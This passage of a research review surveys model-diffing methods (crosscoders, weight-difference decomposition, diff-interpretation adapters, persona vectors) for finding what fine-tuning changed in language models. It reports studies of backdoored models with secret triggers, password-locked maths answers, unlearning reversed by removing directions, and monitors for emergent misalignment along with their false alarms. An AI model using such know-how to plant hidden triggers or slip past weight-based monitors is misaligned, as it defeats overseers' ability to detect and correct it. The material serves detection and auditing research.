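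The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into one feature for each model, a problem called latent decoupling. A single shared feature adds f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖) to the penalty. Two separate features with the same strength add f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_tuned‖, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not prevent the split.

To detect both errors, the researchers test how well a supposedly tuned-only feature explains the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the feature that fits best:

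β_base = argmin_β Σ_x ‖β f_j(x) d_j,tuned − h_base(x)‖²

They compute β_tuned in the same way from the tuned model's activations. The ratio β_base/β_tuned is close to 0 for a feature that really is specific to the tuned model and close to 1 for one equally present in both. They detect shrinkage by computing the ratio on only the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and splitting by computing it on the part the crosscoder did rebuild.

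The correction, a technique called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. Across a batch of inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest feature activations, an average of k per input, and sets the rest to zero. Long directions are no longer penalized, and a concept split into two features counts twice toward the limit.

Minder and colleagues trained both versions on the middle layer of the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B. The original version produced 3,176 tuned-only features, but most failed the test. The BatchTopK version produced fewer, and most of them passed.

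They also checked whether the features affect the output. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far its next-word probabilities were from the real chat model's. With the BatchTopK version, they split the 3,176 features with the highest Δ into a higher-Δ half and a lower-Δ half. Over the first few tokens of an answer, adding the higher half closed 50% of the gap, and adding the lower half closed 6%. With the original version, ranking features by Δ did not identify the ones that affected the output.

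### What chat tuning added to Gemma

The surviving tuned-only features mostly concern how an assistant should respond to a request. Several relate to refusal, with different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes but not to a question about building a bomb. A third reaches a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it mainly responds to questions about the model itself. Others respond to false claims by the user, jokes and missing information.

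A few features come close to style or format. They respond to requests for a certain length, more detail, a summary or a rewrite, so they track what the user has asked for rather than habits the model shows without being asked. The list includes no feature for contractions or formal wording.

That absence is weak evidence about Gemma's style. The researchers looked mainly at tuned-only features, but a habit that tuning suppressed would more likely appear as a base-only feature or as one with a weaker direction in the tuned model. They also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that tuning has made active in different places. Both versions of Gemma surely represent "don't", so the feature could look shared even if tuning changed when the model uses it.

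The crosscoder also works best at the start of an answer. Adding all its features to the base model's activations closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. Contractions can occur anywhere in an answer, so the dictionary could be missing much of the relevant change.

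About 40% of the tuned-only features activate mainly on chat-template markers, so an investigator who runs a crosscoder only on plain web text would miss much of what these features do.

### Ideological features in Llama and Qwen

Crosscoders can also compare models from different companies, since the two models' activations don't need to have the same length. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They reserved 5% of their dictionary's 131,072 features for each model and let both models use the rest. A reserved feature can't help rebuild the other model's activations, which weakens the crosscoder's tendency to learn only shared features.

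The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text before comparing activations. This worked for 992 of 1,000 test texts. Curly quotation marks and apostrophes caused three of the eight failures. Those three would matter little here, but such failures could bias a study of contractions if texts with these characters were more common.

Among Qwen's features was one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. One of Llama's was for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. To test them, the researchers steered each model with the feature's direction d:

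h′ = h + α · s_max · d

Here s_max is the highest strength the feature reached in the training data, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength. Without steering, Qwen refused to explain the significance of 4 June 1989. With α = −1.5, it gave a historical overview. Positive steering on similar questions produced propaganda.

The researchers repeated this with 30 questions per feature, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers. Ratings for party alignment rose and fell with α in Qwen, while the answers stayed coherent. Ratings for American exceptionalism rose with α in Llama. Steering the other model had almost no effect in either case. This is good evidence that the features influence what the models write about these subjects.

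The evidence that a feature belongs to only one model is weaker. The researchers trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate features from one model to the other, and had Claude compare how each feature steered the two models. The ideological features got the highest exclusivity score, 5, but so did features for hiking trails and the web framework Django, though both models presumably represent those concepts. A Llama feature for floating islands also scored 5 because the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", which may mean only that the translation failed.

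The findings also depend on the training run. The broad party feature appeared in all five runs with reserved features, the American one in four, and the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each.

Researchers comparing GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Negative steering stopped the refusals, but the lyrics and passages the OpenAI model then wrote were mostly invented. The researchers had not expected this feature, so it is their best example of discovery. It is also their finding closest to a documented tuning choice. In one unsteered answer, the model's reasoning includes "According to policy, we must refuse", which suggests that OpenAI trained it to follow a rule, although a model's mention of a policy is not documentation from the developer.

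Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. Llama and Qwen differ in their pretraining data, tokenizers and post-training, and any of these differences could produce a feature that only one model has. For example, pretraining on a different mix of news articles could explain Llama's American feature. Qwen's refusal to discuss 1989 looks more like a result of post-training, but showing that would require comparing Qwen with its base model. In preliminary tests, the researchers' method worked poorly on base and tuned versions of the same model.

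### Two tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to explain why one version of a model outperforms another. They compared Google's chat version of Gemma 2 9B with a version that other researchers had further tuned using SimPO, a preference-tuning method related to DPO. SimPO is a documented tuning choice here, and both sets of weights are public.

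LMArena scores were already evidence that SimPO had changed the model's style. The SimPO version scored 20 points higher than the chat version, but only 15 points higher after the site adjusted for style. In maths, the adjustment turned its 10-point lead into a 12-point deficit.

The direct comparison of the two versions found no feature specific to either one, and most values of Δ were between 0.3 and 0.6. This may be the paper's most important result for anyone studying style, because a round of preference tuning that visibly affected human votes produced no distinct feature.

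The researchers then compared each version with the base model. They found 113 features specific to the chat version and 92 specific to the SimPO version, and Claude 3 Opus sorted these into categories. The paper reports each category's share of the features and the relative change in that share. The shares are consistent with totals of 112 and 89 classified features, and the last column gives the counts calculated from those totals.

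| Category | Chat version | SimPO version | Reported change | Implied number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
| Format and structure | 10.71% | 11.24% | +4.9% | 12 → 10 |
| Error handling | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 → 4 |

The paper's most striking figures come from even smaller counts. A 151.7% increase in instruction following is consistent with a change from two features to four, and a 68.5% decrease in hallucination management with a change from four to one. If six instruction-following features were randomly distributed among the 201, at least four would be in the SimPO group about a quarter of the time. Each comparison also used a separately trained dictionary, and Jiralerspong and Bricken found in repeated runs that training noise alone can make features appear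 or disappear.

Boughorbel and colleagues interpret the shifts as effects of optimising for human preferences and use them to explain the leaderboard results. They acknowledge that their analysis can't establish which differences caused the gaps in performance. People did prefer the preference-tuned model's answers, which broadly fits this interpretation, but the feature counts add little further support. The share of the format and structure category, the one closest to style, barely changed, even though style accounted for part of the model's lead.

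### Delta-Crosscoder

A crosscoder spends most of its budget on features that help to rebuild many activations. Narrow tuning may change only a few small components, so the crosscoder can ignore them and still have a low loss. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖ (h_tuned − h_base) − Σ_j f_j (d_j,tuned − d_j,base) ‖²

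The sum covers only the 80% of dictionary features outside a shared group. Shared features help rebuild the activations but can't account for the difference. They also have a larger budget, so common content doesn't use up the places for the other features.

The researchers also change the training texts. They have the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer the other half, then run both models on all the answers. The tuned model's answers reflect its habits, so these texts should make the relevant differences larger and more frequent than ordinary web pages do.

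The researchers tested ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, of the same four kinds used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six that gave harmful advice, two with false facts, one with a secret word and one with a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative lengths. They counted a success if steering with a feature and reading its strongest examples both pointed to the planted behaviour.

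Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier variant with designated shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of the two budgets tested). Steering with the feature for false baking advice made the untuned model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. Researchers had planted every behaviour, so these features match known tuning choices.

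The team compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a control. All the relative lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the added term did not create false differences between the copies.

Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, and both got the top score on the secret word. The lens scored higher on the preference for cats. The scores came from different test procedures, so small differences mean little. Kassem and colleagues also include the tuning data in the crosscoder's training texts by default, which an outsider usually can't do, but they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

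The paired answers are the most promising part of the method for detecting a stylistic habit. If the tuned model writes "do not" where the base model writes "don't", the crosscoder gets thousands of examples of both. But nobody has yet shown that the method works for such a habit, or for the many simultaneous changes that ordinary chat tuning makes.

### Would a contraction habit have its own feature?

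Crosscoders learn features for style. Jiralerspong and Bricken searched the part of the dictionary that Llama and Qwen share for features that resembled certain character traits, and the matches included "Formal, professional, or technical writing style" and informal, blog-like writing. A search limited to model-specific features would have missed these.

A contraction may be too small to get its own feature. One of Delta-Crosscoder's features responds to refusals, and its top tokens include both "cannot" and "can't". That feature groups the two forms by meaning, and its name would not show a change in how often the model uses one rather than the other. The Llama and Qwen crosscoder also leaves about 18% of the variation in the activations unexplained, which could easily include a slight preference between two equivalent forms.

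Even if the right feature exists, the usual way of naming features could obscure what it does. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's work, Claude labeled each feature from its ten strongest examples. The label for the party-alignment feature mentions only human rights issues, dissent and persecution in China, but when the researchers steered the model with that feature, they found that it controls the model's stance. A feature that makes prose informal might be labeled "personal stories" if its strongest examples are blog posts.

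More than 9,000 model-specific features were readable enough to name. That was too many to check by hand, so Claude flagged those that seemed harmful or otherwise concerning, 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. This search was not aimed at style either, so a feature for contractions would not be expected among them.

An investigator could search for the habit directly by recording which features are active just before each possible contraction. They could then remove one feature at a time and repeat the test of "don't" and other informal words to see which features affect the habit and how broadly. A feature found this way in a base model and its tuned version would be much better evidence about tuning than one found by comparing Llama with Qwen.

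## Reading the weight changes directly

Crosscoders and the Activation Difference Lens compare what two models compute while reading some text, so they can miss a change that the chosen text doesn't bring out. The weight files contain every change that tuning made. With both the base and the tuned weights, an investigator can subtract one from the other without running either model:

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

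Each layer has several weight matrices, and each has its own ΔW, the tuned weights minus the base weights. Given an activation a, the tuned matrix produces W_base a + ΔW a, so ΔW a is what tuning added to the output. The subtraction takes minutes, but it produces billions of small, unlabeled numbers.

### The size and direction of a change

The size of ΔW, usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, shows which parts of a model changed most. Goel and colleagues plotted it by layer for 200 small tuning runs on Qwen3 4B. The changes were generally larger in the second half of the network, but the pattern varied from run to run. Size doesn't show what the model learned, since learning algebra and picking up a punctuation habit could produce changes of equal size.

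Singular value decomposition gives more detail. It splits the matrix into a sum of simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction v in the incoming activation and writes along one direction u in the output. The singular value σ is its strength. Take a made-up change with the rows (6, 8) and (0.8, −0.6). It has two parts:

| Part | Strength σ | Input direction v | Output direction u |
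|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

An activation of length 1 along the first input direction adds (10, 0) to the output, while one along the second adds only (0, 1). The first part accounts for 100/101 of the change's squared size, so it describes the change almost completely. Real matrices have thousands of parts, and researchers hope that a few strong ones correspond to recognisable behaviours.

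Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a reason to expect this. If training repeatedly adjusts a matrix on one fixed input v, every step adds some output vector multiplied by vᵀ, so the total change has a single part, with v as its input direction. Actual tuning uses many thousands of different inputs, so the argument is an intuition and not a proof.

A large first singular value can also arise by chance. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent noise of typical size s, the largest singular value is about 2 × √4,096 × s = 128s, even though the matrix has no meaningful direction. For this kind of reason, *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) urges caution about using weight statistics as evidence that alignment training is shallow or deep.

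Comparing the singular values of the full weight matrices before and after tuning can miss changes that appear in ΔW. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) made this comparison for attention matrices and found differences of at most 0.005, which looked like noise. But tuning can also rotate a matrix's singular vectors, which changes ΔW without changing the singular values of the full matrix.

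### Monitoring a model along the strongest directions

In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan decompose ΔW for the final attention matrix and the final MLP matrix, whose outputs are added directly to the model's running activation. They keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

They then run the tuned model on ordinary chats and record, for every direction, the highest and lowest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations after the layer. If a later text falls outside the recorded range on any direction, the program flags it. After n − 1 ordinary texts, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low on a given direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts. The measured rates were mostly below 1%.

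The main tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger, and models that other researchers had tuned to "unlearn" a subject.

| What tuning had planted or removed | Cases flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, one trigger word, small add-on to the weights | 100% | 0.36% |
| Backdoor, any of three triggers (two of them common), small add-on | 67% | 0.24% |
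| Backdoor, either of two rare words, all weights tuned | 93% | 0.60% |
| Backdoor planted through reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Knowledge of Harry Potter removed | 91% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and cyber knowledge removed | 36% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content removed | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper's text reports 93 to 100% for backdoors, which leaves out the 67% in its table. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary chats. A repeat with rarer triggers reached only 70%, though the model used was somewhat incoherent.

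The directions also affect behaviour. When the researchers removed the flagged directions from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, its score on a biology test rose from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning. Reaching that score meant accepting false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary chats. The same treatment did not fully restore the Harry Potter model's knowledge. It began to mention the books again but attributed them to R.L. Stine.

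This kind of monitor cannot flag a habit of avoiding contractions, because it detects only rare events. A model that avoids "don't" does so in ordinary chats too, so the habit becomes part of the normal range. To find the habit, an investigator has to interpret the directions instead.

### What the directions showed in OLMo, Qwen and Llama

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the tuned versions of three public models: OLMo 7B (an early relative of Olmo 3), Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million chats through each model and collected the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. GPT-5.1 summarised ten chats from each end in a label of at most ten words. The researchers searched these labels for keywords and tested some of the results against the models' answers.

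| | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions labelled with "emoji" | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Answers with emojis, out of 50 | 13 | 25 | 3 |
| Directions labelled with "step" | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Maths answers that use the word "first" | 30% | 77% | 70% |
| Directions labelled with "casual" or "slang" | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The emoji result is the closest any of these methods has come to finding a stylistic habit. The labels suggested that Qwen's tuning involved emojis more than the other models' tuning did, and Qwen did use them most when the researchers gave each model 50 prompts suited to emojis. The researchers believe nobody had documented this preference before.

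The evidence only partly supports it, however. OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama but had fewer emoji directions. Some of the 26 labels are also loose matches, such as "ordinary multilingual words, characters, or emojis". The researchers compared the three tuned models with each other, not with their base versions, so the test doesn't show that tuning raised Qwen's emoji use. They also didn't test whether Llama writes more casually than the other two.

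OLMo's tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the labels against it. Emojis were relevant to only about 0.1% of the examples, which fits OLMo's single emoji direction. But the number of directions is no guide to how much of the training data concerned a subject. Refusals made up 1.1% of the fine-tuning examples and had 16 directions, while politics made up 3.7% and had none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the presence of data may not be enough to change behaviour, and recommend testing the model's behaviour as the main check.

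Contractions do appear in the labels. One of OLMo's directions is labeled "Assistant refusal phrases cut mid-word: beginnings of 'don't/doesn't'". This direction seems to concern refusals, which OLMo happens to phrase with a contraction. The label is not evidence that tuning made OLMo prefer "don't" to "do not". To show that, the investigator would also need chats in which the model wrote "do not".

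The short labels also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten most extreme chats, the first and the fourth, were about Chinese politics, but the label mentions only words cut off in mid-sentence. The choice of chats limits the results further. Finding the directions requires no text, but naming them this way does, and a label can only describe something that occurs in the chosen chats. The headline findings of *Watch the Weights* have also changed between versions. The workshop abstract names marketing strategies, which the current abstract replaces with maths and emojis.

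*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* works without the chats by translating each output direction into the tokens it makes more likely, which Zhong and Raghunathan never do. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so an investigator should read the tokens at both ends. This is useful for contractions. If tuning replaced "don't" with "do not", " do" might appear at one end and " don" at the other, whereas Diff Mining's standard ranking shows only increases. But this would work only if one direction reflected that habit and little else.

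### Training a model to describe its own changes

In Diff Interpretation Tuning, Goel and colleagues train an add-on that makes the tuned model itself answer questions about how it differs from its earlier version, much as activation oracles answer questions about activations.

The add-on is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that changes each matrix by the product of two thin matrices. The number of columns in the first one, the rank, is the largest number of parts the change can have. The researchers first make many tuned versions M_i of one model, each with a known change, and write down the correct answer y_i to a question q. They then train a single adapter A to minimise

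L(A) = (1/n) Σ_i L_SFT(M_i + A, q, y_i)

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The tuned versions stay fixed and only A changes. If the adapter learns a general way of turning weight changes into words, it should also work on a version it has never met.

In the first test, the researchers made 4,760 versions of each model and gave every version a favourite topic, such as basketball or the Roman senate, which it mentioned only if the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100 without giving it the code. A language model graded its guesses from 1 to 5, and the average was between 4.1 and 4.8 across five Qwen and Gemma models. Guesses based on the tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored between 1.4 and 2.1.

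In the second test, the researchers trained each version on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. It averaged 4.22 on Qwen3 4B and 4.56 on Gemma 3 4B. The researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they asked the tuned model for a news story and had another model summarise it. This came fairly close, averaging 3.65 and 4.11. The adapter has the clearest advantage when tuning has hidden a behaviour, and a contraction habit is not hidden.

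The adapters failed on changes of a kind they had not trained on. The table shows the average grades for Qwen3 4B.

| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model directly, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

An adapter hardly helped outside its own task, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the small and uniform training set. An adapter trained to report the secret code instead of the topic got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. The researchers suspect that naming a trigger is inherently harder, because the model would have to work backwards through the mechanism that recognises it.

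A third weakness, which matters more for commercial releases, is that the hidden-topic adapters can do worse when all of a model's weights are tuned without a limit on rank. The adapters trained only on changes of rank 1. They did just as well on changes of higher rank, but this kind of full tuning lowered the grade to 2.75 for Qwen3 4B, though Gemma 3 4B still reached 4.58. Goel and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the adapter mainly learns to interpret the activations that weight changes produce, rather than reading the changes themselves.

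Later work tries to cover a wider range of changes. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours, including some that answer maths questions correctly only when given a password, and tests it on models held out from training. *WaXup* (2026) averages the weights of tuned models to create extra training examples. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same set-up and, as its title indicates, aims to detect changes that nobody planted.

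### What one set of weights shows

The weight difference can't be computed without a base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing only the tuned weights of five backdoored models on which using the weight difference had worked almost perfectly. They caught every trigger in two of the models but only 7% in a third, with false alarms on about 10% of ordinary chats. They suspect that the random starting weights obscure the signal.

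The table of token vectors, or embeddings, is easier to interpret because each row belongs to a known token. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step. If a token never occurs in the training text, nothing counteracts the shrinkage of its input vector e:

‖e_T‖ = (1 − ηλ)^T ‖e_0‖

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the decay and T is the number of steps. With ηλ = 0.00003 and T = 100,000, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Very short vectors can therefore indicate tokens that rarely appeared in the training data. Such tokens often make a model produce nonsense. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) introduced automatic ways to find them from the embeddings and the tokenizer.

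A 2025 forum post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, applied this idea to gpt-oss. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training data, which *Introducing gpt-oss* describes as a "mostly English, text-only dataset, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". The post found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, mostly reserved markers and fragments of characters that probably never occurred in training.

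Long vectors were harder to explain. Among English tokens, the longest belonged to words such as " accordingly", " code" and "Moreover". The post offers two explanations. Training may have ended with reinforcement learning on code while other tokens decayed, or training may generally make larger updates to words used in reasoning. "Let's" and "Here's" also ranked near the top, but the length of one vector doesn't show how often a model uses a contraction, such as "Let's" instead of "Let us". A commenter objected that length reflects many factors and that the argument about decay depends on training details that the post assumes.

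Some phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites also had long vectors, although one would expect them to be rare. To test whether these phrases were in the training text, the post's author asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 models, which use nearly the same tokenizer, to translate 50 of them. The models translated some correctly and failed on others. Each phrase is a single token, so a model can't work out its meaning from the characters, and a consistently correct translation is good evidence that the phrase was in the training text.

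The evidence supports few further conclusions. Phrases with more search results on GitHub were more likely to be recognised (a rank correlation of 0.45), but they may just be more common across the whole internet. Some GitHub pages with these phrases are lists of words to block, so a model could have learned an obscene phrase from a moderation tool. The result also concerns which text was in the training data, not how OpenAI tuned the model's style. "Do" and "don" are so common that every developer's training data must have included them.

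*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) decomposes the output matrix, which turns the final activation into logits, and lists the top tokens for the matrix's 30 strongest directions. It compares the lists from before and after post-training for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, but not for gpt-oss-120b, because OpenAI published no base version of that model.

### Merged, rounded and misleading differences

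Some releases combine several tuned models by averaging their weights. The difference from the base model is then an average too:

ΔW_merged = ½ (ΔW_1 + ΔW_2)

Many pairs of changes give the same average, so someone with only the merged file can't recover the original pair. If one model had learned to avoid contractions and the other to use more of them, the two changes could largely cancel out.

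Developers also round weights to save memory. According to *GPT-OSS, OpenAI's first open-weights models since GPT-2*, gpt-oss stores the layers that hold at least 90% of its parameters at 4.25 bits per weight. Rounding is more likely to hide a tuning change that is spread over many directions than one concentrated in a few. Suppose tuning changes each weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by about 0.0005, and rounding the tuned file adds errors of about 0.0015. By the formula for noise, the largest singular value of the errors is about 0.19. If the whole change lies in one direction, its singular value is about 2.05, well above that of the errors. If the change is spread evenly over all directions, its largest singular value is only about 0.06, so the errors hide it.

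A developer could hinder this method by reordering the model's internal dimensions. The model would behave as before, but subtraction would pair the wrong weights. Zhong and Raghunathan note that the unusually large difference would reveal the reordering.

Even a clean ΔW can be misleading, because its effect depends on the activations it multiplies. In the two-by-two example, the first part is ten times as strong as the second. But if a typical activation has a component of 1 along the first input direction and 20 along the second, the change adds (10, 20) to the output, and the weaker part contributes twice as much. Later layers can then amplify or cancel either contribution. An investigator therefore can't judge a direction's importance from its singular value alone, and has to run the model with that direction removed.

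### A test for contractions

None of these methods has yet recovered a preference between two equivalent forms such as "don't" and "do not". Emojis are easier to detect because each one is a distinctive token that can be named in a label.

An investigator could first try this on Olmo 3's public checkpoints. They would subtract the weights before preference tuning from those after it, translate the strongest directions in the difference into tokens, and look for " do" and " don" at opposite ends. Removing a matching direction and repeating the logit test would show whether that direction affects the choice between the two tokens. Not finding one would tell the investigator little, since the habit may be spread over many weak directions.

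Diff Interpretation Tuning could also be used to train an adapter that names stylistic changes. The training would require several thousand versions of a small model, each with a known change, such as fewer contractions, shorter sentences or more dashes. Goel and colleagues needed about 29 seconds and 1.6 cents of computing time for each hidden-topic version of Qwen3 4B, so 4,660 versions would cost about $75, not counting the example answers. Applying the adapter to a real assistant would be harder, because an assistant's tuning changes many habits at once and usually adjusts all of the weights.

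## Finding persona traits as directions in activation space

Subtracting a model's base weights from its tuned weights captures everything that tuning changed but does not identify the traits involved. To make a persona vector, an investigator first chooses a trait, such as sycophancy or rudeness, and then finds the direction in activation space that corresponds to it. This requires only one model, so it also works on releases without base weights, such as gpt-oss. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and used them to predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character.

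### Making and using a persona vector

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, apply the method to 53 traits. For each trait, the model answers questions under two kinds of system prompt, one telling it to show the trait and the other telling it to show the opposite. At a chosen layer, the program averages the activations over all the tokens of each answer x, which gives one vector h(x) per answer. It then averages over each set of answers and subtracts:

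v = mean of h(x) with the trait − mean of h(x) without the trait

Most of the subject matter cancels out because the questions are the same in both sets, so v should mainly reflect the trait.

The vector has two uses. The first is to measure how far a model leans towards the trait, by projecting an activation h onto the vector:

s = h · v / ‖v‖

In a made-up case with only two dimensions, v is (3, 4), which has length 5. An activation of (2, 1) in the original model gives s = (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and an activation of (5, 5) in the tuned model gives s = (15 + 20)/5 = 7. The tuned model's activation is 5 units further in the direction of the trait.

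The second use of v is to steer the model. If the answers then show more of the trait, the direction influences behaviour rather than only correlating with it.

Detection and steering need separate checks. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, studied truthfulness and sentiment and found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The length of v is also a poor guide to how well it will steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that a larger gap between the two sets of activations did not predict better steering.

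### Predicting trait shifts after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues made their vectors by prompting, then fine-tuned models on narrow data. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted the resulting personality shifts and could control them. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen's team could also use the vectors to identify tuning data that would give a model a particular trait. An outsider could do the same for a release with public data, such as Olmo 3.

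Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently on Qwen2.5 14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They tuned the model on either health answers by an "evil" assistant or incorrect health advice, then projected the change in its activations onto a vector for evil. The evil answers caused a larger shift along that vector and more evil behaviour. This supports the link between shift and behaviour, but only in one model. The researchers also measured the shift after tuning, when they could have questioned the model instead.

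A larger test suggests that a single vector catches most dangerous checkpoints but raises many false alarms. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow tuning, for instance on bad financial advice, makes a model harmful in general. The study covered 468 checkpoints from four models and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. A monitor based on a single vector for evil, like Chen's, missed 8 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. A monitor that combined seven traits, including honesty and harmlessness, missed 4 and wrongly flagged 5.

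False alarms occur partly because harmless tuning also moves a model along trait directions. Nghiem and colleagues tuned models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, although the models tuned on harmless answers stayed almost entirely well behaved.

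*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found a similar effect in 24 versions of Qwen3 8B Base, each tuned for a different trait. About half the length of each version's shift lay along one direction common to all of them. Part of a tuned model's higher score on a trait vector can therefore come from tuning in general rather than from tuning for that trait. An investigator can check for this by also measuring the shift along unrelated traits.

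The type of tuning may matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment on insecure code in which tuning a 32B model with a low-rank adapter moved it along the persona direction, but tuning all its weights on the same data did not. Nghiem and colleagues found closely matching directions for the two types of tuning in their dangerous runs, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. This discrepancy matters for inspecting commercial releases because their developers usually tune all the weights.

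### 53 traits in two open-weight models

Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to map the character traits of Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered each model at several layers and strengths, and gpt-oss-20b scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. A trait is "natural" if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is "steerable" if the model starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10. It is "intractable" if the score starts low and steering barely raises it, or if the method produces no usable vector.

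| Group | Traits | Qwen3 8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus evil |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

All nine agentic traits, such as resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. The researchers see these traits as part of how the models work by default. But the models only described what they would do in an imagined task, and the questions were written to bring out each trait. Such questions can raise the unsteered score, most obviously for humour, where one question is "Tell me a joke."

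A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable, and the judgments matched the models' defaults on 16 of them. The psychologist marked seven traits as desirable, including all six natural ones, such as empathy and trustworthiness. None of the ten undesirable traits was natural. The one mismatch was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

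If the six natural traits were picked at random from the 17, all six would be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. However, names such as "boundary-violating" and "over-pathologizing" make it clear which traits are undesirable, so most people would probably have sorted the traits in much the same way. The result shows that the models broadly follow the norms of a good helper, but it does not show that OpenAI or Alibaba tuned them to act as clinicians.

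Steering affected exaggerated or undesirable behaviour the most, and Zeng and colleagues highlight hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. Hyperbole gained the most in both models, rising 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. The fourth-largest gain was in hallucination for Qwen and sycophancy for gpt-oss. The scale explains part of this pattern, because a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points.

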